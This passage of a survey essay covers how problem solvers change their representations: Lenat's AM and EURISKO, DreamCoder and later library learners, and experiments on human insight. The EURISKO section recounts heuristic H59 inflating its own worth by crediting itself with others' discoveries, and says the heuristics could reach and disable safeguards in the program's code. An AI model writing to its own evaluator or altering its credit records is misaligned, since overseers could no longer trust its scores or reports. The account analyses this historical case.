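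The objection is correct that finding a representation can be a search, but it doesn't follow that a system can do without new representations. A program that searches for definitions and then uses them has changed its terms, which is what Cao and Yang say an open-ended system must be able to do. The objection does count against the claim that changing the terms requires some faculty other than search. The lower bound has no bearing on that claim, because it concerns how long proofs must be, not how anyone finds them. Bryant and Heule's program is some evidence against the claim, because it mechanically produced the colour count once people had set the order of work.

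The lower bound also applies to only one rule and one vocabulary. A solver that starts with ordinary arithmetic instead of clauses can write an equation for each square, setting the sum of the variables for the dominoes that could cover it to 1. Every domino covers one black square and one white square, so adding the equations for the black squares gives 32 dominoes, while adding those for the white squares gives 30. The standard school method for simultaneous equations finds this contradiction automatically, in a reasonable time even on large boards. A solver that already has addition needs no concept of colour, so whether a solver has to invent a concept depends on which ones its designers gave it.

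## 1976–2021: Programs that added to their own concepts

In the chessboard proofs, people supplied the definitions that mattered most. In the mid-1970s Douglas Lenat, a doctoral student at Stanford, wrote a program called AM to come up with definitions itself. AM started with elementary ideas about sets and searched for new concepts that seemed worth studying, without a theorem to prove or a puzzle to solve.

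### How AM worked

*AM* (Lenat, 1976) started with 115 concepts, such as set, union and equality, and about 250 heuristics. Each concept had about 25 slots, most of them empty at first, including slots for its definition, examples, generalisations and a "worth" between 0 and 1,000. A definition was a short Lisp program that took an object and returned true or false. AM created new concepts mainly by altering or combining these programs. Lenat gave it no information about numbers or proofs.

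A small change to the definition of equality can produce a new concept. Two lists are equal if both are empty, or if their first items are equal and the rest of the lists are equal too. If you delete the condition about first items, the definition is true of any two lists of the same length, which provides a basis for counting.

AM began looking for an edit like this after it tested 244 random pairs of lists for equality and only two pairs passed. One of its heuristics called for a looser version of any test that succeeds this rarely. The heuristic added the task "fill in generalisations of list-equality" to an agenda, along with a reason and a score for that reason (here 363). AM's main loop took the top task from the agenda, ran the heuristics relevant to it, added any tasks they generated, and repeated.

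The ranking depended on the scores of the reasons, R₁, R₂ and so on, and on the worths of the action (A), the slot (F) and the concept (C):

priority = [√(R₁² + R₂² + …) ÷ 1,000] × (0.2A + 0.3F + 0.5C),

where the first bracket can't exceed 1. Take the task of checking the examples of prime numbers, with A = 100, F = 700 and C = 800, and four reasons that score 200, 300, 200 and 500. The first bracket comes to 0.648 and the second to 630, so the priority is 408. A tenth of that, about 41 seconds, was the computing time AM would spend on the task.

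The formula was Lenat's first guess, and he never needed to change it. When AM alternated between the best task and a random one, it took only twice as long, though Lenat thought it no longer looked like a rational researcher.

### What AM found, and where it stopped

Once AM had the concept of "same length", it used a rule called CANONIZE to find a standard form in which any two lists of the same length would be equal. It replaced every item with the symbol T, so every list of three things became (T T T). Lenat named these lists "numbers". Joining two of them is addition. AM then arrived at multiplication in four different ways and raised its worth because of the coincidence. Running multiplication backwards gave factors and divisors.

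Another heuristic was to look at extreme cases, so AM sorted numbers by how many divisors they have. It found no numbers without divisors, and only the number 1 had a single divisor. It found 24 numbers with two divisors and 11 with three. All 11 were perfect squares whose square roots had exactly two divisors. AM raised the worth of "numbers with 2 divisors" from 100 to 600, and Lenat typed in an instruction to call them primes. AM then conjectured that every number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture). It had no way to prove either conjecture.

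AM defined about 200 new concepts. Lenat judged that about 130 were reasonable to explore and that two dozen of those were significant. He called the other 60 or 70 "real losers". To make one of these, AM applied the operation of composing two operations to itself, then did the same to the result, producing an operation that needs five other operations as inputs. One of the good ideas, a study of numbers with unusually many divisors, was new to Lenat, although Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied such numbers in 1915.

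To test whether AM's heuristics worked only for number theory, Lenat added definitions of points, lines, angles and triangles, with no new heuristics. AM found congruent and similar triangles. This is decent evidence that the heuristics were general, though Lenat ran only one test of this kind and judged the results himself.

AM's performance got worse the longer it ran. It never mastered remainders, dropped exponentiation because it found no obvious properties of it, and didn't come close to fractions. Lenat first thought it had run out of suitable heuristics. AM could define numbers, but nobody had given it rules about numbers, so it relied on rules about objects in general. On this account, AM's representation had grown well enough, but its search was no longer well guided.

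### EURISKO

The obvious remedy was to let the program discover heuristics too. In EURISKO, AM's successor, a heuristic was a concept like any other, so heuristics could modify heuristics. Lenat reports in *EURISKO* that the early results were terrible. Each heuristic had an IF slot and a THEN slot, many of which contained more than a page of Lisp, and a random change to that much code nearly always breaks it.

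Over six years, Lenat and his colleagues split the two slots into dozens of narrower ones. Many rules ended by printing something, for instance, so they gave printing its own slot. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and changes began to produce sensible new rules. EURISKO also created slots itself, about one for every seven heuristics it found. When it was designing circuits, the slot for a device's parts began to fill with dozens or hundreds of entries, so EURISKO replaced it with separate slots for gates, wires, channels and other kinds of part.

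This was a real but modest change of representation, made by the program itself. Lenat also made EURISKO's control loop editable so that the program could improve it, but its edits always introduced bugs. In mathematics, EURISKO ran for 500 hours and produced 200 concepts that it rated as interesting and that Lenat found interesting too. They included 11 heuristics and 7 types of slot, but none of the heuristics was a powerful one about sets or numbers.

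EURISKO became famous for designing a fleet for a war game, the Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron tournament. Players spent a trillion imaginary credits on spaceships, under more than 100 pages of rules. Each ship had about 50 parameters with roughly ten values each, which allowed some 10⁵⁰ possible designs. Lenat entered 146 concepts describing the game and a conventional fleet of 20 large ships. EURISKO varied the fleet, simulated battles, and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. One rule recommended choices just short of extreme.

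EURISKO's final fleet had 96 of the 100 ships allowed, most of them slow, heavily armoured and covered in small weapons. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire left EURISKO with 81 ships and the enemy with 15 of its 20. After the fifth, the enemy had none. EURISKO won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and it won again in 1982 with a fleet of fast ships that had no armour.

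Many of the winning ideas exploited loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

EURISKO spent 1,300 hours designing its fleet for the tournament. Every 12 hours or so, Lenat went through the results, deleting heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarding those he liked. He credited himself with 60% of the victory and EURISKO with 40%, and added that neither could have won alone. The program's 40% was mostly better search, because the tournament rules fixed what a fleet could be and which side had won, and EURISKO learned which designs to try. Google DeepMind's later FunSearch and AlphaEvolve also rely on a fixed automatic scorer to choose among variants.

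The circuit work depended more on the choice of terms. EURISKO first described devices in terms of charge carriers, electric fields and regions of treated silicon. It quickly rediscovered the diode and a standard transistor, because both had short descriptions in those terms. James Gibbons, the engineer advising the project, decided that this description was too low-level, and the team, rather than EURISKO, switched the terms to conduction paths. Heuristics about symmetry then led to the best result, a compact three-dimensional device that computes two logical functions at once. About one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting.

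### The heuristic that took the credit

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, soon reached a worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat and his colleagues couldn't see why, so they watched it run and found that whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

H59 and the crew of 101 both exploited a scoring rule, but they differ in what they did to it. The fleet really did win under the rules that the tournament's judges applied. H59 made no discoveries and altered the record from which EURISKO calculated worth. It could do so because the heuristics had access to all of the program's code, and for the same reason they could have disabled any safeguard written in that code. Lenat eventually moved a small part of the program out of their reach. (Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, would instead require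 a proof that a change is beneficial before making it.)

This is an early case of self-modification going wrong, but it isn't an ontological crisis, because "worth" and "discoverer" meant the same after H59 appeared as before. The danger came from letting the system write to its own evaluator, and a program that never invents a concept could do that just as easily.

### Why it worked, and why it stopped

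By the early 1980s Lenat had changed his mind about AM. He now thought it had explored short Lisp programs rather than mathematics itself. Many of these programs happen to define useful mathematical ideas, because Lisp's designers had built it on mathematical foundations, so a random edit to two lines of Lisp had a fair chance of producing another good concept. But AM built new definitions out of old ones, and as they grew from a couple of lines to half a page, the same edits mostly produced rubbish. Heuristics had no such natural fit with Lisp, which explained EURISKO's early failures.

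This explanation attributes the problem to representation instead of search. Lenat still wanted better heuristics, but he now considered a suitable language "even more necessary". He also became more modest about AM's discovery of arithmetic. AM had started with the concept of a bag, a collection that can contain the same item more than once, and bags are the natural way to represent numbers to be added or multiplied.

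In *AM*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) mainly asked whether anyone could tell which explanation was right. They used the program AM as an example of AI research that relies on impressive performance while leaving its techniques obscure. Lenat's thesis supports them on one important point. It presents the heuristics as separate rules in English, but many of them were tangled together in the code, so he couldn't easily measure what each one contributed. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain its successes and failures. That is a little hard on Lenat, who spent years on a successor, EURISKO. But EURISKO changed the heuristics, the slots, the control loop and the subject matter, so it couldn't show which change had helped.

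Ken Haase at MIT made the most detailed attempt to rebuild the programs, in a version called CYRANO. Lenat and John Seely Brown of Xerox had explained that AM worked because its Lisp code fitted its mathematics. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1986) accepts this explanation but argues that it is incomplete. Multiplication was only one edit away from AM's starting concepts, and "divisors of" only five, so an exhaustive search would have found both. AM's achievement was to create intermediate concepts, such as number, that made the later ones look interesting. Each concept it added also became material for the next round, so every new layer of concepts has to preserve the initial fit between code and meaning.

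CANONIZE failed this test. It could recognise only a handful of simple changes to lists, such as replacing or reordering their items. Its output, a row of Ts, had no further structure of that kind to recognise, so the rule that gave AM numbers was obsolete after its first success. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, a sequel with the same main title, calls the missing property closure, meaning that whatever a system uses to form concepts must be able to work on the concepts it has formed. Haase also points out that AM had only a list of five Ts, not the general idea of "all lists with five items". Lenat supplied that idea when he named the list a number.

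CYRANO's replacement for CANONIZE would explicitly create the class of five-item lists. It would then carry operations over from the old concepts to the new ones, so that joining lists would automatically become addition. The same rule could later group numbers by their remainders, or group pairs of numbers into fractions, which AM never reached.

An early version of CYRANO reproduced about half of AM's reported performance, but in 1987 the new version wasn't far enough along to help Haase decide which abstractions to pursue. This is a serious gap because closure also makes the number of possible concepts grow very quickly. Combining 100 concepts in ordered pairs gives 10,000 possible combinations. Combining all of those in the same way gives 10⁸, and a third round gives 10¹⁶.

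Haase's requirement still seems necessary, since a process that can't use its own products has to stop. But AM invented new primitives, kept them and built on them, and it still stalled, which counts against a simple version of Cao and Yang's argument. If open-ended improvement needs new terms, it needs ones that make the next useful terms easier to find, and some way of recognising them.

### DreamCoder and the value of a short description

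Lenat's *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (1983) includes such a criterion among the steps by which a theory grows. In that step, new definitions are made to shorten the most useful conjectures. Kevin Ellis, Catherine Wong and colleagues turned a similar idea into a formula in *DreamCoder* (2021). Their system writes small programs to fit given examples. If the examples show that [3, 1, 2] should become [1, 2, 3] and [9, 4] should become [4, 9], for instance, the system has to find a program that sorts lists.

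DreamCoder repeats three stages. In the first, it searches for programs that solve its tasks, trying the most probable first. In the second, it looks for fragments that recur in its solutions and adds the best of them to its library as named functions. In the third, it trains a neural network to predict from a task's examples which functions will be useful. The training data are the tasks it has already solved and random programs generated from the current library, which are the "dreams" in its name. The next search then has more functions to use and better predictions of which ones will help.

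The second stage tries to make the library and the solutions as short as possible when taken together. If L is a library and p₁, p₂, … are the solutions found so far, DreamCoder looks for the L that minimises

length(L) + Σᵢ min length(pᵢ′ given L),

where pᵢ′ ranges over different ways of writing the same program. Length is measured in bits, and an item with probability P costs −log₂ P of them, so common functions are cheap and rare ones are expensive.

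A simplified example shows how the sum works. Suppose a language has 16 equally likely symbols, so that each costs log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The system has written three programs, with each operation placed before the things it applies to:

- x² + y² is + × x x × y y
- (x + y)² is × + x y + x y
- x⁴ is × × x x × x x

Each has seven symbols and costs 28 bits. The recurring fragment is something multiplied by itself, so the system could define "square z" as × z z. The definition has three symbols and costs 12 bits. The programs become

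- \+ square x square y (five symbols)
- square + x y (four)
- square square x (three)

There are now 17 symbols to choose from, and each costs log₂ 17, or about 4.09 bits. Whether the definition is worth having depends on how many programs use it:

| Programs to store | Bits without "square" | Bits with "square" and its definition |
|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 28 | 32.4 |
| x² + y² and (x + y)² | 56 | 48.8 |
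| All three | 84 | 61.0 |

With only the first program, the definition adds more bits than it removes, but with all three it gives a net reduction of 23 bits. It also shortens the search, because a seven-symbol program is one of 16⁷, or about 268 million, strings, while "square square x" is one of 17³, or 4,913. The earlier example with ten operators involved the same trade-off, but here the system works it out itself.

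Recurring fragments are often hard to find because the programs containing them look different. A program that doubles every number in a list and one that subtracts 1 from every number may share no long string of symbols, although both do something to each item. DreamCoder therefore considers many equivalent ways of writing each program. The two list programs can be rewritten so that they share a function that applies any given operation to every item. In one case, DreamCoder represented about 10¹⁴ rewritings in a data structure with about a million nodes.

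### What the library added

Ellis and colleagues tested DreamCoder in eight areas, including list processing, drawing, building towers of blocks and finding physical laws. In text editing, they trained it on 128 problems and tested it on 108 from a programming competition, allowing ten minutes for each. It solved 3.7% of the competition problems before training and 79.6% afterwards.

That comparison combines the effects of the library and the network. To separate them, Ellis and colleagues also tested versions that lacked one or the other. The full system did better on the test problems than either version, so both parts contributed. Systems with deeper libraries, in which learned functions call other learned functions, tended to solve more problems, with a correlation of 0.79. This doesn't prove that depth was the cause, since longer training also produces deeper libraries.

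DreamCoder found a sorting program in under ten minutes, using functions it had learned from easier tasks. Written in the original primitives, the program has 32 function calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimated that a brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years to find it. A cleverer search would take less time, so the estimate doesn't measure how much every possible search would lose without the learned functions. But the example does show that a few layers of definitions can make a long program practical to find.

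In another test, DreamCoder learned 93% of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities after building functions for adding and multiplying vectors. In a third, it started from a minimal version of Lisp and reinvented standard tools for processing lists, using about a year of computing time on a single processor.

People still chose DreamCoder's tasks, the examples used to judge whether a program was correct, the initial primitives and the rule that shorter is better. The choice of tasks mattered because DreamCoder builds its library by compressing solutions it has already found. If every task is too hard at the start, it has nothing to compress. It also doesn't invent new tasks to be judged on, so it isn't open-ended by the definition that requires having no fixed objective.

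The compression rule also misses definitions that become useful only in combination with others the system hasn't found, like the counters in the chessboard proof, because it rewards a definition for shortening existing programs. In Cao and Yang's terms, DreamCoder partly closes the vocabulary gap, but it closes the verifier gap only for primitives that are already useful in existing programs.

DreamCoder repeatedly changes its representation without changing its goals. The library functions it adds are only abbreviations, and the examples that define success stay the same throughout.

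### Later library learners

Later systems made the method faster and then added language models. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, by Matthew Bowers and colleagues (2023), introduced Stitch, which fills in a blank template piece by piece instead of listing the many ways to rewrite each program. It discards any template that can't beat the best one found so far. Stitch was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's compression stage, used about a hundredth of the memory, and produced libraries that compressed programs about as well or better. But it lacked much of DreamCoder's ability to find fragments that appear only after rewriting.

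*LILO* (Gabriel Grand and colleagues, 2023) combined Stitch with a language model that writes candidate programs. The model also gave each new function a readable name and a description. This helped it use the functions later, because a language model is more likely to use a function it can understand. Compression doesn't measure this benefit, since two functions with the same code have the same length whatever their names.

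A system that has a library may not use it. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Ian Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2024) examined two systems in which language models build libraries of reusable lemmas or functions for mathematics. Both reportedly outperformed systems without a library, but they hardly ever reused what they had stored. Further tests suggested that most of the improvement came from correcting errors and comparing several attempts at the same problem, which are ways of searching harder.

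## 1984–2026: Experiments on how people change their view of a problem

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues checked whether language models reused what they had stored. Psychologists test people in a similar way, by checking whether solving one problem makes others of the same kind easier. It should if the person has changed their view of the problem, but not if they have merely found an answer.

In 1984 Ohlsson began working on a theory of how restructuring happens, which the Gestalt psychologists had left unexplained. In his account, a new problem reminds people of problems they have met before. That experience shapes their first representation, including the objects they notice, the actions they consider and the results they would accept as a solution. If the representation leaves out the solution, they run through the ideas it allows and reach an impasse, which they can escape only by changing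 the representation.

### Constraints and chunks

*Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving* (Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues, 1999) describes two ways people change their view of a problem. In constraint relaxation, the solver drops an assumption about what counts as a solution. People normally assume they must open a locked door without damaging it, so they look for a key. In an emergency they may drop that assumption and look for an axe. In chunk decomposition, the solver breaks a familiar unit into parts, as when someone stops seeing the numeral X and sees two crossed sticks. Knoblich and colleagues think the mind does these things in response to repeated failure, and they don't claim that people do either on purpose.

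The theory, now known as representational change theory, also predicts which changes are hardest. People should drop a narrow assumption before a broad one, because a broad one affects more of the representation. They should also break up loose chunks before tight ones. In Roman numerals, VII is a loose chunk because V and I have meanings of their own, while X is a tight chunk because a single slanted stick means nothing.

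Knoblich and colleagues tested this with matchstick arithmetic, in which the solver has to make a false equation in Roman numerals true by moving one stick. One example is III = III + III, which means 3 = 6. Most people first try to change the numbers, since those look wrong, but no such move works. The solution is to turn the upright stick of the plus sign on its side to make a second equals sign, giving III = III = III. To find it, the solver has to accept that a plus sign can change and that an equation can simply set a number equal to itself, both of which school arithmetic discourages.

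In Experiment 1A, 20 students at the University of Hamburg worked on six problems of four types, with five minutes for each, and then on six new problems of the same types. These are the median times:

| Type | Example | What has to change | First meeting | Second meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | VI = VII + I → VII = VI + I | Numbers | 40 seconds | 33 seconds |
| B | I = II + II → I = III − II | A number and an operator | 155 seconds | 38 seconds |
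| C | III = III + III → III = III = III | An operator and the form of the equation | 300 seconds | 10 seconds |
| D | XI = III + III → VI = III + III | A number, by taking X apart | 140 seconds | 42 seconds |

Knoblich and colleagues counted an unsolved problem as 300 seconds, so more than half of the students failed the first type C problem. As predicted, problems took longer when they required students to drop broader assumptions, and taking apart an X took longer than moving a stick between VII and VI. In Munich, another 38 people tried different problems of the same four types, with similar median times (43, 126, 300 and 104 seconds).

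### Why transfer is the telling result

The times in the last column are hard to explain by better search alone. A student who solves an equation by trying moves must search again for the next one, while a student who has come to see a plus sign as two movable sticks can use that in every later problem. General practice doesn't explain the improvement either, because it would also have shortened the times for type A, which hardly changed.

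Students might still have been just copying the earlier solution to a problem that looked similar. To test this, Experiment 2 gave 78 students in Chicago a second set of problems. Depending on the group, this set repeated the first exactly, had the same numerals in a new order, had new numerals in the same order, or had new numerals in a new order. The overall success rate rose from 66% on the first set to 96% on the second, where it was between 95% and 99% in all four groups. Students were a little faster when the problems were more similar. The median time on type C was 6 seconds for students who saw the same equation again and 19 seconds for those who saw new numerals in a new order.

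Experiment 3 separated the two kinds of difficulty. Some of its 34 students began with equations that already had two equals signs, such as VI = III = III, which becomes VI = III + III. All of them solved this reversed type C problem, compared with 61% of those who began with the ordinary form. The reversal made little difference to type D (69% and 61%), presumably because seeing an unusual equation doesn't help people take an X apart.

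These results are good evidence that people keep a new representation and apply it elsewhere, but weaker evidence about how people find one, because the experimenters told the answer to anyone who ran out of time. Many students must have got their new view of type C from that explanation. Oddly, the hardest type also became the quickest. Knoblich and colleagues suggest that people recognised those problems by their three identical numbers. If so, some students may have learned the trick of turning the plus sign, which is a new operator but a narrower change than a new idea of what an equation can be.

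A new representation can also become an obstacle. *Facilitate Insight by Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation* describes an experiment in which people solved 27 matchstick problems in a row by changing an X into a V. Only 10% could then solve a problem that required changing a plus sign into an equals sign. They had replaced one habit with another, much like the seven-year-olds who had seen the box used as a container.

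### The nine-dot problem and slow progress

The main rival theory grew out of a different puzzle, in which the solver has to cross out nine dots arranged in a three-by-three square by drawing four straight lines without lifting the pen. Ormerod, MacGregor and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptual recoding of new ideas during and after solution*, report that typically fewer than 5% of people succeed within ten minutes. One solution runs up the left column to one space beyond it, then diagonally down through two dots to a point one space to the right of the bottom row. It returns along the bottom row, then goes up the diagonal through the centre.

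The traditional explanation is that people see a square and won't draw outside it. But in 1981 Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba told people to go outside the square, and this didn't help much. In *Information-processing and insight* (2001), MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle proposed that the difficulty lies in how people judge their progress. Someone with a certain number of dots and lines left wants each line to cross out at least

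dots remaining ÷ lines remaining.

At the start, each of the four lines must cross out an average of 9 ÷ 4, or 2.25, dots. A line along the top crosses out three, which leaves six dots for three lines, or two each. The next two sides of the square cross out two dots each, so the attempt still seems to be on track. Two dots then remain, one in the centre and one on the left edge, and no single line from the pen's position crosses both. People learn only on the last line that the approach has failed, and there are many other promising ways to begin. According to MacGregor and colleagues, people look for new kinds of move only when the available ones fall short of the required average. On this view, people who can plan further ahead should discover sooner that the approach will fail.

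Their experiments support this. They gave people the first line of a solution, either a horizontal line extending beyond the square or a diagonal inside it. People did better with the diagonal, even though the horizontal line shows that leaving the square is allowed, which should help if people are reluctant to leave. The diagonal makes failure obvious sooner, because the next two lines inside the square can cross out only three more dots, compared with four after the horizontal line.

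Ormerod and colleagues tested the same idea with a version that allows only three lines. The solution is a long, narrow zigzag of slightly slanted lines, which works because the dots have some width. Each line must cross out three new dots, and after the first line, no move inside the square does so. Although this version looks harder, 35% of 69 people solved it, compared with 12% of 67 others who tried the four-line version.

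Everyone then saw the correct solution and, half an hour later, tried the other version. The success rate on the four-line version rose to 42% among those who had started with three lines. Those who had started with four lines showed no gain on the three-line version, which 33% solved. This difference is hard to explain by constraint relaxation. Both solutions leave the square, so if leaving it is the whole insight, seeing either solution should have helped with the other. Ormerod and colleagues suggest that having three lines may also encourage people to see three rows instead of a square. That would itself be a change of representation, though most attempts at either version stayed inside the dots.

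An earlier study by Ormerod and others found that people who have solved the nine-dot problem before can fail to solve it again. Of 40 such people, 16 could not solve it in two 30-second attempts. Thirteen of those 16 drew outside the square, so they had apparently remembered the main idea but still had to search for the right lines.

### Tests of one theory against the other

Jones (2003), in *Testing Two Cognitive Theories of Insight*, compared the theories on a puzzle that neither had been designed for. The solver slides cars around a six-by-six car park to let a taxi out. People tend to move the taxi only after clearing its path, but in the critical puzzle they have to move it earlier to make room for the other cars.

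Jones gave 39 students four practice puzzles and then a critical puzzle. The first group's practice puzzles became increasingly hard. The second group had the same practice but saw the critical puzzle rotated 90 degrees, and the third had only easy practice puzzles. If people only monitor their progress, the groups should do equally well, because the critical puzzle has the same cars and legal moves for all of them. Jones predicted from representational change theory that the second and third groups would do better, because rotation encourages a fresh look and easy practice gives people less chance to form unhelpful habits. Seven of the 13 students in the first group solved the critical puzzle without a hint, compared with 12 of 13 in each of the other groups.

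That favours representational change, but the prediction was rather flexible. Jones notes that common sense suggests the opposite, since easy practice should leave people less prepared. Other details fit the theory less well. Jones defined an impasse as a move on which a student looked at the puzzle for at least two standard deviations longer than that student's average. All 30 solvers with usable eye recordings had an impasse before they first moved the taxi, but only five had one immediately before that move. Five of the eight students who needed a hint had already moved the taxi and put it back.

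Progress monitoring has modest support as an explanation of when people got stuck. MacGregor and colleagues had estimated that 64% of people look one or two moves ahead and 36% look three ahead. If so, the far-sighted students should get stuck before clearing any cars, and the others only when they reach the third blocking car. Jones found that 30% got stuck before clearing any cars and 54% at the third blocking car, with the rest in between. The far-sighted students all solved the puzzle, in 21 moves on average. Of the others, 70% solved it, in 37 moves on average. The support is modest because Jones tried several measures of being stuck and used the one that fitted best.

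The eight-coin problem gave a similarly mixed result. The solver has to move two coins so that each of the eight touches exactly three others, which is possible only by stacking coins. Ormerod, MacGregor and Chronicle found that people solved it faster when no first move on the flat table could make a coin touch three others. Without a promising flat move to try, they looked for something else sooner. In later versions of the puzzle, people also struggled to give up the assumption that the coins must lie flat and to break up groups of coins that appeared to belong together.

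Ormerod and MacGregor (2020), in *The complementary roles of knowledge and strategy in insight problem-solving*, gave people matchstick equations whose solution has the form X = X = X. Only 12% solved the problem when the numbers were small, compared with 62% when one number was LI (51) and so was plainly responsible for the error. The solution involved moving a stick from that number, so searching for the move that most reduced the error led people to it. Other people started with an equation that already had two equals signs, and more than 70% of them succeeded whether the numbers were small or large.

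Ormerod and MacGregor conclude that a search for progress is enough to explain how people find solutions, without constraint relaxation. That seems too strong, because the unfamiliar form of the answer made a very large difference when there was no clue in the numbers, as Ohlsson's theory predicts. Their results do show that people with a good clue can find an unfamiliar answer without first changing their idea of an equation.

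### Putting search and representation together

Several psychologists have combined the two theories. In *Insight and search in Katona's five-square problem* (2014), Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich asked 168 people to rearrange matchsticks that formed five squares so that they formed four. One hint narrowed the search, and another encouraged a new representation. Either hint alone had little effect, but both together raised the success rate significantly. Some people had so many moves to try that they never got stuck, and others found the right representation but still faced a large search. In the combined theory, people cycle through searching, getting stuck and changing the representation.

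Wareham (2017), in *The Roles of Internal Representation and Processing in Problem Solving Involving Insight*, turned this combined theory into a formal model and asked how hard its problems are for any algorithm. Even if the solver never has to relax a constraint or break up a chunk, the search is intractable, meaning that the worst cases take more than polynomial time (assuming, as nearly all computer scientists do, that P ≠ NP). The problems remain intractable if the solver has few operators and constraints and the solution is short, but become tractable if the problem's description and the number of chunks in it are also small. These worst-case results reveal little about any particular puzzle, but they rule out the idea that restructuring is what makes such problems hard in general.

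None of this explains where a new idea comes from. Ormerod and Ross, in *Modelling Insight as a Creative Domain*, object that dropping an assumption doesn't tell a solver where to look next. Most people have probably never seen an equation like III = III = III, so they can't be uncovering a memory of one. Solvers also need their knowledge of arithmetic to check the answer, which seems to conflict with the claim that they have suppressed that knowledge.

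Their alternative is PRODIGI, a program that learns from its failures. It chooses moves by how much progress they seem to make until none is good enough, then compares its failed attempts to see how they differ. For example, two attempts at the nine-dot problem might both cross out five dots, but one turns through 90 degrees and the other through 45. Their lines can also differ in length, because neighboring dots are √2 apart along a diagonal instead of 1. PRODIGI then treats angle and length as things it can vary, and tries lengths it hasn't used. Eventually it may draw a line past the edge of the square without representing the idea "go outside the square". Kaplan and Simon's solvers instead looked for what stayed the same across failed attempts.

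Ormerod and Ross report that PRODIGI comes close to human performance on the nine-dot problem. Its builders gave it a list of properties to inspect, including length, angle and direction, but not the solution. It can discover that length matters, but it can't invent the concept of length.

Ormerod and Ross also describe a view in which new ideas come from handling objects. People fiddling with real matchsticks can pull a plus sign apart, and people tidying coins may stack them without meaning to. They then see a possibility they hadn't thought of. This is an easy way to leave a representation, as long as the solver's description omits moves that are physically possible.

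### "Aha" and the timing of the change

Much of this is hard to settle because people can't reliably report when they have restructured a problem. Ormerod and Ross think many researchers are mistaken to treat the "aha" feeling people often report, a sudden certainty that the answer is right, as a sign of restructuring. They cite a 2018 study by Webb and colleagues in which people reported the strongest feelings of insight for anagrams and the weakest for classic insight puzzles. People also have the feeling about wrong answers, and in a study by Ross and Arfini it was about as common without an impasse as with one.

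Solving a so-called insight problem also doesn't prove that the solver restructured it. Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich, who helped to develop the theory, wrote that "each problem can be solved without insight" if the solver starts with an adequate representation and suitable heuristics.

Eye movements give more objective evidence. Knoblich and two colleagues found in 2001 that people working on problems like type C looked mostly at the numbers. Those who went on to solve the problem looked more at the operators in the last third of their time, while the others didn't. *Metareasoning*, a review from 2025, accepts this as good evidence that solvers form a more effective representation. But the last third could be more than a minute long, so the result doesn't show whether the change was sudden.

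In 2019 Merim Bilalić and colleagues divided the solving time into tenths and reported a gradual shift. *Tracing Cognitive Processes in Insight Problem Solving* (2023), by Graf, Danek and colleagues from the same group, shows that whether the shift appears gradual or sudden depends heavily on the statistical method. In data from the problem VI = VI + VI, solvers' attention to the plus sign jumped just before they answered. A standard analysis of variance smoothed that jump into a steady rise, while a method that looks for break points placed the change about nine-tenths of the way through. A third, more flexible method handled this jump well, but when solvers were given a hint, it placed the change in attention before the hint.

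A weakness of the break-point method is that the researcher has to specify in advance how many breaks to look for. "Sudden" is also relative to the total solving time. For someone who took four minutes, a tenth of the time is 24 seconds, long enough for quite a lot of search. Solvers who succeeded only after a hint shifted their attention gradually. The eye movements fit the claim that people change what they attend to, but don't yet establish a single typical speed for the change.

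### When to stop searching

Suppose that a solver could choose between searching further and looking for a new representation. In September 2026, Aenugu (2026), in *Mathematics for and by Human Cognition*, proposed a rule for that choice. Let X be the problem and r a possible new abstraction. The solver should look for r if, on average,

cost of finding r + cost of solving X with r < remaining cost of solving X without r.

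Cost can include time, computation and memory. The solver doesn't know the right-hand side, so it has to estimate it from experience. Aenugu divides each step's progress by its cost and calls a sustained fall in this ratio a bottleneck. People may feel a bottleneck as tedium when they repeat long calculations, or as frustration when their attempts keep failing. MacGregor and colleagues compare progress with what the solver still needs, and Aenugu compares it with cost, but both use poor progress as the signal to try something else.

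Suppose a student expects to solve a problem in 60 minutes using methods she knows. Finding a better method would take 180 minutes, and solving the problem with it would take another 5. If she has only this one problem to solve, she should keep searching with the methods she knows, because switching would take 185 minutes. But if she works for two hours without success and now expects to need another 300 minutes, it makes sense to look for the new method.

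Reuse matters even more. If the student has n similar problems, she pays to find the method once and saves 55 minutes on each:

| Similar problems | Known methods | Find the new method first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 minutes | 185 minutes |
| 3 | 180 minutes | 195 minutes |
| 4 | 240 minutes | 200 minutes |
| 10 | 600 minutes | 230 minutes |

Over ten problems, the new method saves more than six hours. A solver that considers only the current problem would never look for the method, so it would spend 600 minutes on the set.

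The student might also spend 180 minutes and find nothing. If she succeeds with probability p, her expected saving on ten problems is 550p minutes, so the attempt is worthwhile only if p is more than about 0.33. That probability is difficult to estimate because nobody knows how long it takes to find a new idea. Aenugu says nothing about how a solver finds abstractions, and she offers historical examples instead of an experiment. One is John Napier, who complained of the tedium of long multiplications and invented logarithms to avoid them. She acknowledges that no one has shown that boredom causes people to restructure a problem. The rule is best read as describing what a sensible solver would do. It adds the time spent on discovery to the drawbacks and savings considered in Cao and Yang's test for new primitives.

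### What applies to machines

Aenugu also argues that poor memory helps people to invent abstractions. Someone who can consider only a few ideas at once has to group them. If 1,000 concepts are arranged in nested groups of ten, a solver needs to look at 10 items on each of 3 levels, or 30 in all, instead of up to 1,000. She suggests that machines might benefit from similar limits, or from signals that act like boredom.

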